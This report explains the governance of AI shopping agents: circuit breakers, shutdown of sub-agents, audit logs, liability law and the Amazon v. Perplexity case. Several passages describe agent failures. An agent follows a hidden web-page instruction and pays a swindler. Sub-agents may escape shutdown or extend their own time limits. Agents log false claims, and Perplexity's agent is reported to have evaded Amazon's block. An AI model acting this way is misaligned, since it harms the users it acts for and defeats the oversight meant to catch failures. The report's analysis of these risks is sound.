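A circuit breaker is a rule that automatically pauses activity when a measure passes a limit. For example, a marketplace might suspend payments to any account that receives first-time payments from more than 50 agents within ten minutes. The pause gives a person time to check whether the account belongs to a thief or to a shop with a popular sale.

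Stock exchanges have used circuit breakers for decades, with mixed results. During the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, an automatic safeguard stopped trading in an important US futures contract for five seconds. Prices then steadied and began to recover, according to the US market regulators' *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). China introduced a breaker for its whole stock market in January 2016 and withdrew it within a week, after it closed the market early on two days. Critics argued that investors had rushed to sell before the breaker could halt trading.

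Agents might respond to a known limit in the same way, and a thief could stay just below it. Under the marketplace's rule, the thief could collect 49 payments of $400, or $19,600, without triggering the breaker. A competitor could also trigger it by sending 51 agents to a rival shop. The marketplace can limit the damage to that shop by pausing only new payments to its account and reviewing the pause quickly.

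A cooling-off period delays every deal, without needing a pattern to trigger it. The marketplace might hold the clinic's $389 for 24 hours and let the office manager cancel without giving a reason. With such a delay, the employee whose agent bought him a second snowboard could have cancelled the purchase, which was within budget and would not have triggered a breaker.

A cancellation period mainly burdens sellers. A shopping agent could reserve the same printer at twenty shops and cancel nineteen orders the next day, leaving those shops with stock they could have sold to others. A marketplace could limit the number of open reservations or charge a small fee for each cancellation. A cancellation period does not suit a taxi or a hot meal, which the customer needs before the period ends.

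### Suspension and shutdown

A supervisor should be able to intervene without shutting everything down. Reid and colleagues recommend that reviewers have the authority to stop an agent, pause its work, take away a tool, undo prepared actions or return the task to people. If the clinic's agent starts ordering strange printers, the office manager could remove its power to pay but let it keep sending appointment reminders.

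Shutting down one agent may leave others running. An agent that starts sub-agents has to pass the shutdown on to them, and they have to pass it on to any agents they started. A sub-agent that doesn't receive the shutdown may keep running without a supervisor. Reid and colleagues suggest automatic time limits as a second safeguard. With a one-hour limit, an abandoned sub-agent can run for at most another hour, unless it can extend its own limit.

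Stopping halfway through a task can also cause harm. If an agent buying a printer for a clinic stops after paying but before giving the delivery address, the clinic has paid for a printer that the seller can't deliver. The software should record which steps are complete and which it can undo. It can also reduce the risk by preparing several steps without carrying them out, then completing them together after a final check.

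This works fully only within one organisation. Once the clinic's agent has placed a binding order with Northside, the clinic cannot reverse it alone. It has to ask Northside, use the marketplace's dispute process or go to court, and all of these take much longer than the purchase did.

### How a log works across organisations

Resolving a dispute between the clinic and Northside will depend on their separate logs, but Reid and colleagues note that entries in such logs cannot normally be matched. The clinic's log may record that its agent placed order 17 at 10:04, while Northside's records only that request 88213 arrived at 10:05.

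A shared identifier can link the two. The clinic's software creates one for the whole purchase, and every later message includes it. Each log entry also records which entry led to it.

| Entry | Who records and signs it | Content | Follows from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The clinic | The office manager asks for a printer under $400 | – |
| 2 | The authorisation server | The shopping agent may buy one printer for up to $400 | 1 |
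| 3 | The shopping agent's operator | The agent orders a $389 printer from Northside | 2 |
| 4 | The shopping agent's operator | The payment agent may pay Northside $389 | 3 |
| 5 | The payment agent's operator | The agent pays $389 | 4 |
| 6 | Northside | Northside receives the order and ships the printer | 3 |

No party needs access to another's whole system. After a complaint, an investigator collects the entries with the same identifier and puts them in order. If entry 3 specifies a laser printer and entry 6 an inkjet, the mistake happened at or after the handover to Northside. If entry 3 already specifies an inkjet, the investigator looks at the shopping agent.

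Signatures prevent one company from secretly changing another's entries, but Northside could still change its own entry and sign it again. To prevent this, each company sends a digest of every new entry to an independent log, which returns a signed receipt. If Northside later replaces "inkjet" with "laser", the changed entry's digest will not match the receipt. The independent log should be a transparency log, so that its operator cannot secretly change old entries either.

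Reading the records is harder than storing them. If each of the company's 500,000 daily actions produced two kilobytes of records, the total would be about one gigabyte a day. Reid and colleagues suggest tools that search, group and summarise the records, and a standard form for each handover that states the task, the sender and the recipient. They also propose testing reviewers by asking them to reconstruct a finished job from its records.

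### The IETF's AUDIT proposal

The most developed plan for such logs comes from Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, a draft for the IETF. It has four types of record:

- Interaction records contain what the user asked for, approved or refused.
- Delegation records contain who gave authority to whom, and with what limits.
- Authorisation records contain each change in what an agent may do.
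- Action records contain what the agent did, as the service that carried out the request observed it.

The last point matters because the design does not assume the agent is honest. Northside's record of the order it received can contradict the agent's account of the order it sent. Kühlewind and Birkholz also want the service that stores the records to be independent of the agent. They allow a simpler arrangement in which agents exchange records over their existing connection and each operator keeps its own store. This requires the parties to trust those operators more.

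The design adds two kinds of evidence. Attestation is a signed statement of which software produced a record and how it was configured at the time. A transparency log issues receipts showing that the record existed by a certain time. A company can use either, both or neither, depending on how much is at stake.

AUDIT is meant for investigations after the event. It could supply data for live monitoring, but Kühlewind and Birkholz's proposal does not cover that use. AUDIT would not have stopped the 1,000 payments to a thief, though it would help the company find out how they happened.

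The proposal builds on existing standards, including OAuth for delegation and WIMSE for identity. The main new item in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026), the request for an IETF meeting on the subject, is a common data model for the records. The draft charter, included in the email thread *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter* (Brooks, 2026), would leave auditing policy to others, so the standard would define how to record an approval but not which purchases need one. When Brooks asked how participants would prove their identity, Kühlewind replied that the group would rely on other groups' work.

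AUDIT is still at an early stage. The IETF declined Kühlewind's first request for a meeting on 6 July 2026. Flanagan confirms that a session took place at IETF 127 in November. It was a "birds of a feather" meeting, where participants discuss whether a subject deserves a working group. The IETF agenda set aside 30 of the session's 90 minutes for open discussion of the scope and draft charter, and excluded presentations of draft solutions.

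The architecture is still an individual draft that the IETF has not adopted. It will expire on 11 March 2027 unless its editors renew it. The field names in its examples are placeholders. Companies can use the design as a guide to what to record, but they cannot yet expect another company's software to interpret the records.

### What a signed log cannot prove

A signed log entry, like a signed agent card, can still be false. If the comparison service records that it checked twenty shops when it checked only two, the log will keep that false entry unchanged. A receipt from an independent log shows only that the entry existed when the company submitted it, so Northside could get a genuine receipt for an entry that was false from the start.

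Records kept by the other party can expose some lies. If the comparison service claims to have contacted twenty shops and eighteen have no record of it, the claim is doubtful. This check fails if the shops keep no records or help with the deception. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their design cannot handle a service that refuses to record what happened, or operators who all collude.

The logs of two honest companies may also disagree. The clinic's log might record a promise of delivery on Friday, while Northside's records Monday. If each company signs only its own log, the signatures cannot settle which message the agents exchanged. If each agent signs a receipt for every message when it arrives, both companies have proof of the same text, although they may still interpret "delivery date" differently.

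A log is even weaker evidence of why an agent acted. Investigators can keep the written chain of reasoning that some models produce, but Reid and colleagues note that this text does not always match how the model reached its decision. An approval record shows that the office manager's account approved the purchase, but it does not show whether she read the details.

Even complete and truthful records may not identify anyone at fault. Reid and colleagues distinguish cases where the decisive step is hard to find from cases where no such step exists. If two pricing agents tacitly colluded, for example, the log would contain hundreds of reasonable-looking price changes. An investigator could attribute the result to the two agents together but not to any single step.

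More detailed records also create privacy risks. Kühlewind and Birkholz recommend sending only a digest to a public log and keeping the content elsewhere. But a plain digest may not hide a short entry. Someone who suspects that the clinic paid Northside between $300 and $500 could calculate the digest for every price in that range and look for a match. Adding a secret random number to the entry before calculating the digest prevents this.

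The shared identifier makes users easier to track, as a reused credential does. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest encrypting it so that only chosen auditors can read it, or using a different identifier for each service when nobody needs to link the records. Even then, an entry in a public log reveals that something happened and when.

### Sharing incident reports

Logs help the parties involved in a failure, but other companies could avoid the same failure if they learned about it. Reid and colleagues find that the main public collections of incidents, such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor, mostly record harm that has already become public, so they over-represent dramatic cases, such as a Replit coding agent deleting a company's live database. Companies rarely publish the smaller failures they find internally because this could damage their reputation.

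Those smaller failures are often more useful. If ten companies discover that their agents misread "delivery date", each may assume the fault is in its own system. A shared collection of these failures would show that the problem lies in how agents from different companies communicate, and a marketplace could fix the definition for everyone.

One possible model is the confidential reporting system that NASA has run for pilots and other aviation workers since 1976. NASA removes names from the reports and is separate from the Federal Aviation Administration, which enforces the rules. Someone who breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, though accidents and crimes are excluded. People therefore have a reason to report near misses that nobody else would have noticed.

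A similar report on an agent failure could include the model and version, the tools involved, what happened, how the company noticed and what fixed it. It should also include roughly how many actions the agents had taken, since ten failures in 10,000 purchases are a serious problem, but ten in 10 million may be less urgent. The body that receives the report could ask for digests from the company's log, which would make it harder to invent a failure later to harm a competitor.

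Some details need to stay private until developers have fixed the weakness involved. For example, a report that explained exactly how a web page took over a shopping agent would help other attackers. The body could warn affected developers first and publish a general description afterwards.

A marketplace operator can make reporting a condition of membership. In an open environment, reporting would be voluntary unless a law required it, and companies would hesitate to report a failure if a customer could then use the report to claim damages.

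## Liability and public regulation

A log may show how a purchase went wrong, but the law determines who has to pay for the loss. Suppose the clinic's shopping agent uses a comparison service from a store. The service follows a hidden instruction on a web page and recommends a shop that does not exist. The payment agent then sends the swindler behind the page $389 for a printer that never arrives. The store had approved the comparison service, and an auditor had certified it.

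The swindler owes the clinic its money, but the clinic does not know who he is. It can instead try to recover the money from the companies whose agents or checks failed.

| Party | What the law could require | Main obstacle for the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the comparison service | Reasonable protection against known attacks | The clinic probably has no contract with it |
| Operator of the shopping agent | The service it promised | Its terms may cap what it has to pay |
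| Operator of the payment agent | A check that the payee is the approved one | The clinic's own agent authorised the payment |
| Store | The checks it advertised, and quick removal of harmful listings | It may have promised only to host the listing |
| Certifier | A competent examination and an accurate certificate | The clinic must show that it relied on the certificate |
| The clinic, as principal | Sensible limits on its agent | Its own carelessness may reduce what it recovers |

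The answers differ between countries, and courts have decided few cases about agents built on language models.

### When an agent's deal binds its principal

In law, an agent is a person who acts for someone else. An employee can bind an employer by acting within the authority the employer gave them, or the authority the employer led the other side to believe they had. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as an instrument rather than an agent in this sense. A court would therefore normally treat the shopping agent's order as the clinic's own act.

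The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, lets two programs form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did. It also lets a company prove who sent an order by showing how well its security procedure works. A signed credential would therefore help Northside show that an order came from the clinic.

Liability is harder to settle when an order exceeds the agent's limit. If the agent has a $400 limit but agrees to pay Northside $430, Northside can argue that the clinic sent the agent to buy and should accept the result. The clinic has a better defence if Northside had seen the limit. Hiding the limit helps the agent bargain, but makes it harder for the clinic to argue later that Northside should have known about it.

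A United Nations model law on automated contracting, adopted in 2024, takes a similar approach. A party cannot rely on an automated action if that party knew, or should have known, that the other side could not reasonably have expected it. The model law has no force until a country adopts it.

Singapore's highest court has considered a dispute of this kind between simpler programs. In 2017 a fault at the currency exchange Quoine let a trading company's program sell ether at about 250 times the market price. Quoine cancelled the trades, and in 2020 the court held that this broke its contract with the company. To decide whether the company had knowingly exploited a mistake, the court asked what its programmer knew when he wrote the program. That test suits a program with a fixed pricing rule, but it would be much harder to apply to a language model that chose its own price during a negotiation.

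### Contract, negligence, product liability and consumer law

A contract claim is the clinic's simplest option, but it can probably bring one only against the shopping agent's operator. If the clinic pays $20 a month and the terms limit damages to one month's fee, it recovers $20 of its $389 loss. The operator might then claim against the comparison service under a separate contract, which may have its own cap.

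A negligence claim does not require a contract, but the clinic would have to show that a company owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused the loss. Courts in the United States and England are reluctant to award damages for purely financial loss unless the company took on some responsibility to the person who relied on it. That exception might cover a certifier that addressed its certificate to customers, if the clinic had read the certificate and it covered the version in use.

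It is harder for a company to avoid responsibility for what its own agent tells a customer. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about a discount. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

Product liability can make a manufacturer pay for a defect without proof of carelessness. The EU's new Product Liability Directive counts software as a product and applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. A court may presume a defect or its effect if the case is so complex that the victim would have excessive difficulty proving it. But the directive compensates people for injury, damaged private property and lost private data, so the clinic, a company with a purely financial loss, could not use it. A patient might be able to claim if the clinic injured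 them because its agent had ordered the wrong anaesthetic.

Consumer law protects private buyers more than it protects businesses. A consumer in the EU can return most goods bought online from a trader within 14 days without giving a reason, so a person whose agent bought an unwanted snowboard from a shop would not need to establish who was at fault. EU law also bans hiding payments for a higher place in search results. That rule covers a comparison service that secretly sells its top rank, but it was written to protect consumers who read the results themselves, and it is unclear how courts would apply it when only an agent reads them.

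### Several causes and unknown operators

A claim can succeed even when a loss has several causes. If the clinic lost its money because the comparison service repeated a false recommendation and the payment software failed to check the payee, a court can hold both companies responsible and let them divide the cost.

The clinic's problem is more serious if it cannot show which company failed. Suppose exactly one of three companies was at fault and, based on the evidence, the probability is 40% for the developer, 35% for the operator and 25% for the store. In an ordinary civil case, the clinic has to show that its claim against a company is more likely true than not. It would lose against all three, although one of them caused the loss.

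Courts sometimes relax this rule. In the Californian case *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters fired carelessly in the same direction and one hit a companion. The companion could not prove whose shot it was, so the court required each hunter to prove that it was not his. The exception would help the clinic less, because two of the three companies had done nothing wrong.

Some harms have no wrongdoer. When two pricing agents keep prices high without an agreement, a buyer may find no careless act or broken promise to sue over. Reid and colleagues raise the further problem of an agent with no accountable principal, either because someone set it up to act for itself or because it has outlived the company that ran it. Existing law requires a person or company that owes the duty, and there may be none.

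Even a strong claim can fail if the victim cannot identify the operator. American courts often let a victim sue an unnamed defendant and then order a hosting or payment company to name the defendant. But a lawyer at $300 an hour would charge more than the clinic's $389 loss within 80 minutes, probably before finishing the first application for such an order. If 1,000 clinics had each lost $389, a joint claim for $389,000 might be worthwhile, but each clinic would first have to learn about the others.

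### Amazon's case against Perplexity

The most prominent court case about shopping agents concerns a disguised agent. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet with an optional Assistant that can shop for the user. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed in the Amazon store. Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026).

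According to Amazon's complaint, as summarised in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon then put up a technical barrier to block the Assistant in August 2025, and Perplexity released a version that evaded it within 24 hours. Amazon sued in November under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and its Californian equivalent, which prohibit unauthorised access to computers.

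Amazon argued that a shop must be able to identify agents to manage security. In its cease-and-desist letter to Perplexity, Amazon (2025) objected that Perplexity's terms gave the company broad rights to collect passwords and payment details while disclaiming responsibility for keeping them safe. It also complained that Comet gave customers a worse service, for example by not offering to add a product to an existing delivery. In court, Amazon argued that Perplexity's servers were active participants because they directed the Assistant inside customers' accounts.

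Insurance Journal (2025) reported that Perplexity called Amazon's demand bullying and a threat to users' choice. Perplexity's narrower legal argument was that none of its computers had entered Amazon's systems and that the Assistant acted only on a user's instructions. It compared the Assistant to a browser that fills in a customer's address at checkout.

A district judge considered it a close question but sided with Amazon in March 2026 and temporarily barred the Assistant from the store. On 4 August the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, cancelled that order. Its reasoning depended on how Comet works, which Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, describes in detail:

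1. The browser on the user's own computer requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
2. The Assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers.
3. The servers return instructions for the next step.
4. The browser carries out the step on Amazon's site.

Perplexity's servers thus never contacted Amazon's directly. The court also held that the user, not the Assistant, accessed Amazon's computers, because the federal law applies to people and companies and the Assistant is "a tool, not a person". WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains that the judges were also reluctant to stretch a criminal law against hacking, since Amazon's reading could have exposed ordinary shoppers to prosecution. The Knight Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026) describes a similar concern that this reading would deter journalists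 and researchers who use automated tools.

On 18 August, Amazon asked the full appeals court to reconsider the ruling, according to FindLaw. The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case continues in the district court because the appeal concerned only the temporary order.

The ruling does not give agents a general right to enter websites. The court expressly left other claims open and noted that Amazon can still regulate its own customers through its terms of service. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomes the decision but warns that Perplexity may still lose on other grounds. In comments on the same page, the law professor Eric Goldman raises the possibility that Amazon might bring its claims against users if they are the ones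 who enter the site.

Amazon has since turned to contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that did not match how its own servers worked. The August ruling relied on a particular account of Comet's servers, so evidence of a different design could change the result.

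Amazon also blocked Meta's Muse that weekend, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the service. Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details, though Meta says the agent cannot see passwords. Muse may be in a weaker legal position than Comet because its browser runs in a data centre instead of on the shopper's own computer. A developer could move the browser to the customer's device, which would change who is legally responsible but would not help the shop recognise the agent.

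### Which public rules apply to agents

Governments have started to address agents, but mostly through advice or through laws they wrote for AI in general.

| Instrument | Binding? | Whom it addresses | Dealings between different owners' agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duty to disclose AI | Yes | Developers of AI that interacts directly with people | Not covered unless a person takes part |
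| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Developers and professional users of listed systems | No specific rules |
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | No | Organisations that deploy agents | Some advice |
| Five Eyes guidance | No | Organisations that adopt agents | Treated as a security risk |
| US AI Agent Standards Initiative | No | Companies and standards bodies | Yes, through future standards |
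| China's rules on generative AI and labels | Yes | Public AI services, online platforms and app stores | No specific rules |

**European Union.** Under Article 50 of the AI Act, developers of AI systems that interact directly with people must design those systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Fines for breaches can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies.

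The EU has recently delayed other parts of the act through Regulation 2026/1744, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates for high-risk systems as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, confirms that the delay does not cover the duty to tell people they are dealing with AI, which has therefore applied since 2 August 2026. Older systems that generate text, images, audio or video had until 2 December 2026 to mark their output as artificial.

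The disclosure duty would do little for Amazon or Northside. If Northside's sales agent chats with the office manager, its developer must make sure she knows it is AI. If it exchanges messages only with her shopping agent, the developer does not have to tell anyone. The duty does not cover a shopping agent that sends requests to a shop's server, because the agent is not interacting directly with a person. Even when the duty applies, it requires disclosing only that the other side is AI, not who operates it or what authority it has. An ordinary shopping agent is unlikely to count as high-risk, whereas an agent that screens job applicants would.

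Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. It advises organisations to assess and limit risks in advance, keep people meaningfully accountable, use technical controls, and help users act responsibly. The framework is voluntary, but organisations remain liable under ordinary law for what their agents do. It could still influence a negligence case, because a court may consider published guidance when deciding what a careful company would have done.

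Cybersecurity agencies from the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) issued *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* in 2026. They advise organisations to start with low-risk tasks and avoid giving agents broad access to sensitive systems. This advice helps an organisation such as a clinic limit its own agent, but it places no duty on agents run by strangers.

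**United States.** NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. The initiative supports industry standards, open protocols, and research on security and identity. NIST also has a separate project on proving agents' identity. This work comes closest to addressing the problem of agents with different owners, but the resulting standards would be voluntary unless a statute, regulator or contract required them.

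**China.** Interim rules in force since August 2023 bind companies that offer generative AI services to the public in mainland China. Rules in force since September 2025 also require visible and hidden labels on AI-generated content. App stores must ask whether an app generates such content and check its labelling. They therefore already have a legal duty to inspect apps, but only for labels. Neither set of rules settles who pays when one company's agent misleads another's.

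### Gaps that no single organisation can close

Reid and colleagues identify problems that companies and voluntary groups may be unable to solve alone. They make no policy recommendations and leave lawmakers to decide whether to intervene.

One gap is that no one issues identities to agents on the open internet. The study suggests that a standards body with government funding may be best placed to bring the parties together, but notes that none has taken on the task.

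Another problem is how to stop a failure that spreads across platforms. Suppose a widely used registry starts sending agents to fake shops. One marketplace can suspend its own payments, but the same agents may keep paying through ten others. The marketplaces have no procedure for stopping together, and the first to act may face claims from honest sellers for lost business. Reid and colleagues find it unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it triggered such a halt. A law could protect operators who act in good faith, provided they record their reasons and review the halt quickly.

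The study also describes failures that companies discover internally and never share, and harms with no decisive cause. A reporting duty could address the unshared failures. For harms with no decisive cause, lawmakers could create a compensation fund paid for by the marketplace's members, or make the marketplace liable for specified losses whether or not it was careless. Both would spread the cost of the harm, but a careful company might have to pay for harm done by somebody else's agent.

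### Mandatory identification

The best argument for mandatory identification is that swindlers will not join a voluntary scheme, so it mostly identifies companies that are willing to be found. As long as many honest agents also stay anonymous, a shop loses customers if it refuses anonymous agents. If identifying an accountable party were mandatory, honest agents would do so and the shop could refuse the rest.

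Financial markets provide a precedent. Since 2018, EU rules have required investment firms to obtain a standard 20-character identifier from a corporate client before trading for it. Private organisations issue the identifiers under public oversight. This works because an investment firm stands between the client and the market and can refuse to trade. An agent on the open web may not encounter an intermediary that can refuse it until it tries to pay.

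Identification also gives websites more power. Amazon has its own shopping assistant, and it could exclude competing agents more easily if they had to identify themselves. A law could require identification and also forbid large platforms from rejecting agents merely because they compete. The platform could still block an agent for a security fault, but somebody would have to judge whether the fault was real.

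A public list of every agent and its owner would make users easy to track. The law could instead require each agent to carry a pseudonym from a regulated issuer, which would know the owner's name and disclose it only under a court order. Shops could then pursue the owner after a fraud, but a breach at the issuer could still expose millions of users.

### Licences and a public supervisor

Licensing would go further by requiring anyone who offers an agent service to get permission first. It could keep out developers with a record of fraud and set minimum standards for security and insurance. The main difficulty is scale. If a regulator spent 40 hours reviewing each of the roughly 177,000 public MCP tools that Stein counted, the first round would take more than seven million hours, or a year's work for about 4,000 people, and many tools would change before it ended.

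Fixed costs also favour large companies. If a licence cost $20,000 a year, a developer with 200 customers would need to recover $100 from each, while one with 200,000 customers would need only ten cents. Lower fees and simpler procedures for small developers would help, as would requiring licences only for the riskiest activities, such as holding customers' money, and not for activities such as comparing printers.

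A public supervisor could collect complaints, demand logs from several companies and order a marketplace to suspend a service, all without licensing anyone in advance. These powers would be especially useful for losses like the clinic's, which are too small to justify separate lawsuits but may add up to a large fraud. The supervisor could also investigate pricing agents, because it could obtain records that no buyer can see.

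The supervisor would need strict limits, however, because it could abuse its access to users' records just as a central auditor could. It should have to show a reason before demanding detailed records, and companies should be able to appeal against its orders. It would also need technical staff, and the companies it supervised could probably pay them more.

### The case for voluntary standards

Voluntary standards can change faster than laws. Engineers have not yet agreed on how an agent should sign a web request or pass authority to another agent, and a law that required one method now might force everyone to keep using it after a better one appeared. Small developers can also use an open standard without waiting for an official's approval.

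Voluntary adoption can become nearly universal if powerful companies encourage it. Secure web connections spread partly because Let's Encrypt made certificates free, and partly because Google's Chrome browser began marking every unencrypted site as "not secure" in 2018. Large shops and payment companies could put similar pressure on agents. But private companies would then set conditions of entry that resemble law, without the public consultation and appeals that a law normally involves.

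Voluntary standards are weaker when one party pays for a precaution and another benefits. Better checks at the comparison service protect the clinic, but the service bears their cost and may lose customers to a cheaper rival. Liability can correct this if victims can sue. Victims usually cannot sue when losses are small, causes are uncertain and operators are anonymous, so the case for a legal duty is stronger there.

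A law could specify who must be accountable and leave the technical method to standards bodies. For example, it could require an identifiable party behind any agent that spends money, and accept any credential that meets a published test. Payment companies and large marketplaces could enforce the rule because they are few, easy to find and often already regulated.

This arrangement would also make cross-border enforcement easier, though not complete. The EU AI Act already applies to foreign developers that offer systems in the EU, but a fine is hard to collect from a swindler with no assets there and a false address. A payment company in the EU can refuse to send him money wherever he is. It cannot stop him from taking payment in cryptocurrency, and it may also refuse honest developers from countries whose records it cannot check. Governments could reduce such refusals by recognising one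 another's identity checks, provided the checks were strict enough to keep swindlers from all registering in the most lenient country.
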